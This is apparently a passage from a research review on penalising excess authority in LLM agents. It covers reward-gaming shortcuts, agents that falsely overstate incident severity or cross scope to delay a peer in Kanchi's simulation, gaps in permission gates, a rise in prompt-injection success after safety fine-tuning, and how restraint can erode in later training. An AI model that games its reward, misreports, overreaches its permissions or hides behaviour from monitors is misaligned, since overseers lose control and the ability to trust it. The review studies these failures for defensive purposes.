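An agent can also reduce its measured excess without using less authority. Gaps in the six scores allow this, since a scorer with no scale for payments may rate a large payment the same as a small one. A coarse scale has a similar effect. Under the Microsoft privilege levels that Xu studied, an agent could swap a narrow permission for a much broader one without changing its score.

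The RUBAS reward guards against a related shortcut, in which a policy may drop its reasoning to meet the safety criteria. It scores each trajectory from −1 to 1 against weighted criteria for tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. Loye and colleagues then subtract 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. Meeting another 10% of the criteria, by weight, usually adds 0.2, so dropping the reasoning raises the reward only if it lets the agent meet more than another 30%.

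The paper presents the shortcut as something a policy may do, so the risk is a reason for precaution rather than an observed failure. The remedy checks only whether the reasoning is empty, so a few words of filler would satisfy it.

Kanchi observed agents doing harm through actions that a scope check permits. In the incident queue, each agent owned one incident and needed a shared slot to resolve it. The slot went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay its peer by lowering the severity of the peer's incident, which was a crossing, or by overstating the severity of its own, which the scope check permits.

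Kanchi tested two defences. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident the agent didn't own, and the other was a smaller model that judged each call before it ran. Both stopped every crossing. Agents still overstated their own incident's severity five times in 240 defended runs, and once this made the peer miss its deadline. Neither defence could detect this, because the agent was changing only its own incident.

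There were only five cases, and Kanchi's defences blocked crossings instead of training agents to avoid them. The result shows only that a penalty limited to crossings would also miss false reports, not that a penalty would push agents towards making them.

An agent can learn to overreach in ways the penalty doesn't score. Measured excess then falls, but other evidence of overreaching doesn't. For example, files may still change without a reason, or other users may still complain. A developer can look for this failure by leaving some checks out of the reward and having people read a random sample of the best-scoring trajectories. If they find an unscored kind of authority, the developer can add a scale for it, but an agent can then learn to exploit gaps in that scale too.

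Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach the agent to hide that behaviour, which neither Tu and Tu nor Yang and colleagues tested for. Checks kept out of the reward can help reveal this too, because training doesn't directly push the agent to pass them.

### Restraint that does not last

Restraint learned with one set of tools may not carry over to another. Tu and Tu's agent was no more restrained than the untrained model on ToolPrivBench until they trained it on similar tasks. They explain this by citing research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly changes which existing behaviours a model selects. They expect the model to return to its earlier behaviour in a setting that differs from training and gives no cues.

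If that is right, a reminder should help, and the least-privilege prompt did. After the extra training, the agent completed 532 scenarios with the prompt and 533 without it. Stating the rule wherever the agent works therefore helps without much reducing task completion, though the agent still overreached in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

A model can improve on a familiar safety test while getting worse in ways the test doesn't measure. Loye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of safe behaviour. Its harm score on malicious requests fell from 52.9 to 8.1, but the success rate of attacks that plant instructions in tool results rose from 5.5% to 21.9%. A developer who had tested the model only on malicious requests would have missed that rise. The training used imitation and no penalty, so the result only suggests, by analogy, what a penalty might do.

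Later training could also gradually weaken the agent's restraint. Developers often train a model further to improve a particular skill, and if the new reward counts only success, it no longer favours narrow tools over broad ones. Suppose an agent uses the calendar tool in seven attempts and the workspace tool in one, and one calendar attempt fails. The mean reward is 0.875, so the successful workspace attempt has an advantage of +0.125. The seven calendar attempts average slightly below zero because the failure outweighs the six successes. This update favours the workspace tool, and if that tool were even slightly more reliable, many such updates would gradually shift the agent towards it.

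Neither study of excess authority tested whether training on success would undo a learned preference for narrow tools, but Chen and colleagues' EAPO experiments provide indirect evidence. Qwen2.5-3B made 0.62 tool calls per mathematics question and 1.49 per knowledge question when it was only prompted to use tools, and 1.13 and 2.54 after GRPO training without a penalty on tool calls. Many of the extra calls were probably useful, since its mathematics score rose from 37.0 to 51.7, but Chen and colleagues also give an example of a trained model calling tools for trivial questions. Training on success can therefore increase tool use, though this doesn't show that it would undo a preference for narrow tools.

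A rise in OPUR from one version of the agent to the next is a sign of this failure, especially if task success improves at the same time. To catch it, a developer has to repeat the restraint tests after every training stage, with both familiar and unfamiliar tools. The developer can also keep the penalty in later rewards or mix penalised tasks into later training, as Tu and Tu did. Those tasks will probably protect only the kinds of restraint they exercise.

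### Using a penalty behind enforced limits

Defenders of penalties can reply that enforced limits have gaps too. Tu and Tu argue that a permission gate stops only the kinds of action it treats as risky, and an agent may be able to make the same change another way, such as by editing a file instead of running a command. They cite two evaluations of the automatic gate in Claude Code. Anthropic reported that the gate missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. In an outside stress test, the miss rate was as high as 81%, and the gate did not examine 36.8% of actions.

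A trained preference reduces how often the agent tries to get an overreaching action past such a gate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 overreaching actions a day and the gate misses 17. If training halves the number of proposals and the gate still misses the same share, only eight or nine get through. But if the training penalty and the gate use the same rules, training may remove mainly the actions that the gate would have stopped, and all 17 could still get through. The scorer should therefore look at evidence that the gate doesn't use, as Tu and Tu's audit of each action's effects does.

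A preference can also cover actions that nobody thought to forbid. Users rarely list what is off-limits, as Qu and colleagues point out. When they gave four coding agents the same request to tidy a folder, three deleted the backup of the passwords. A gate would have prevented this only if its rules protected that file. An envelope sets how much authority is enough, so an action that scores higher counts as excess even if nobody foresaw it. But deleting the backup might score the same as deleting a temporary file, in which case the penalty would depend on a separate check of what was left in the folder.

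Enforced limits are also often looser than the task requires. Kanchi notes that organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a similar gap within a single task. A coding agent copying a timeout setting from one file to another needs access to the second file for only part of the job, but a fixed list of permitted files may leave that file open for the whole run. The paper proposes a monitor called PORTICO, which grants the access when that part begins and withdraws it afterwards.

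Where the limits are looser than this, the agent's preferences determine how it uses the extra access. But Tu and Tu's penalty might not help in this example, because a second, needless edit to the same file could leave the trajectory's highest scores unchanged.

Tu and Tu present their training as an addition to enforced limits. Yang and colleagues call their work "orthogonal" to such limits because it concerns how an agent chooses among tools it is already allowed to use. Kanchi concludes that a model's disposition isn't a dependable control, since even the models that refused to cross a limit seldom refused because the action was out of scope.

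In Kanchi's incident simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 runs without a defence, and the peer missed an avoidable deadline in 15. With the fixed rule enforced, there were no crossings or missed deadlines, and both agents finished in all 40 runs, up from 16. The rule worked because the simulation gave both agents enough time to finish and had a clear record of who owned each incident, which is often less clear in real work.

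Enforced limits make several of a penalty's failures less serious, but they don't remove them.

| Failure of the penalty | What enforced limits change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching under pressure | The gate blocks forbidden actions however much the agent would gain | Overreaching within the agent's permissions |
| Too much caution | The developer can use a smaller penalty, because the gate handles the gravest actions | Unfinished tasks and needless requests for help |
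| Satisfying the meter | The gate can block actions that the scorer ignores | Harm through permitted actions, such as false reports |
| Restraint that does not last | The limits stay in force after retraining or a change of model | More attempts at forbidden actions, and more needless use of permitted ones |

The last column consists mostly of actions that the gate allows. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the same point about systems that check every tool call against fixed rules. The check guarantees only that calls stay within the boundary it governs. A call can satisfy every rule even though the evidence behind it is out of date. For example, a payment to an approved supplier would pass even if someone had cancelled the order an hour earlier.

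A gate also gives the developer a record of blocked attempts. If their number rises after further training or a change of tools, the agent may have become less restrained, and the developer can investigate before one gets through. A fall is harder to interpret, because the agent may be overreaching less or may have moved to actions the gate doesn't recognise.
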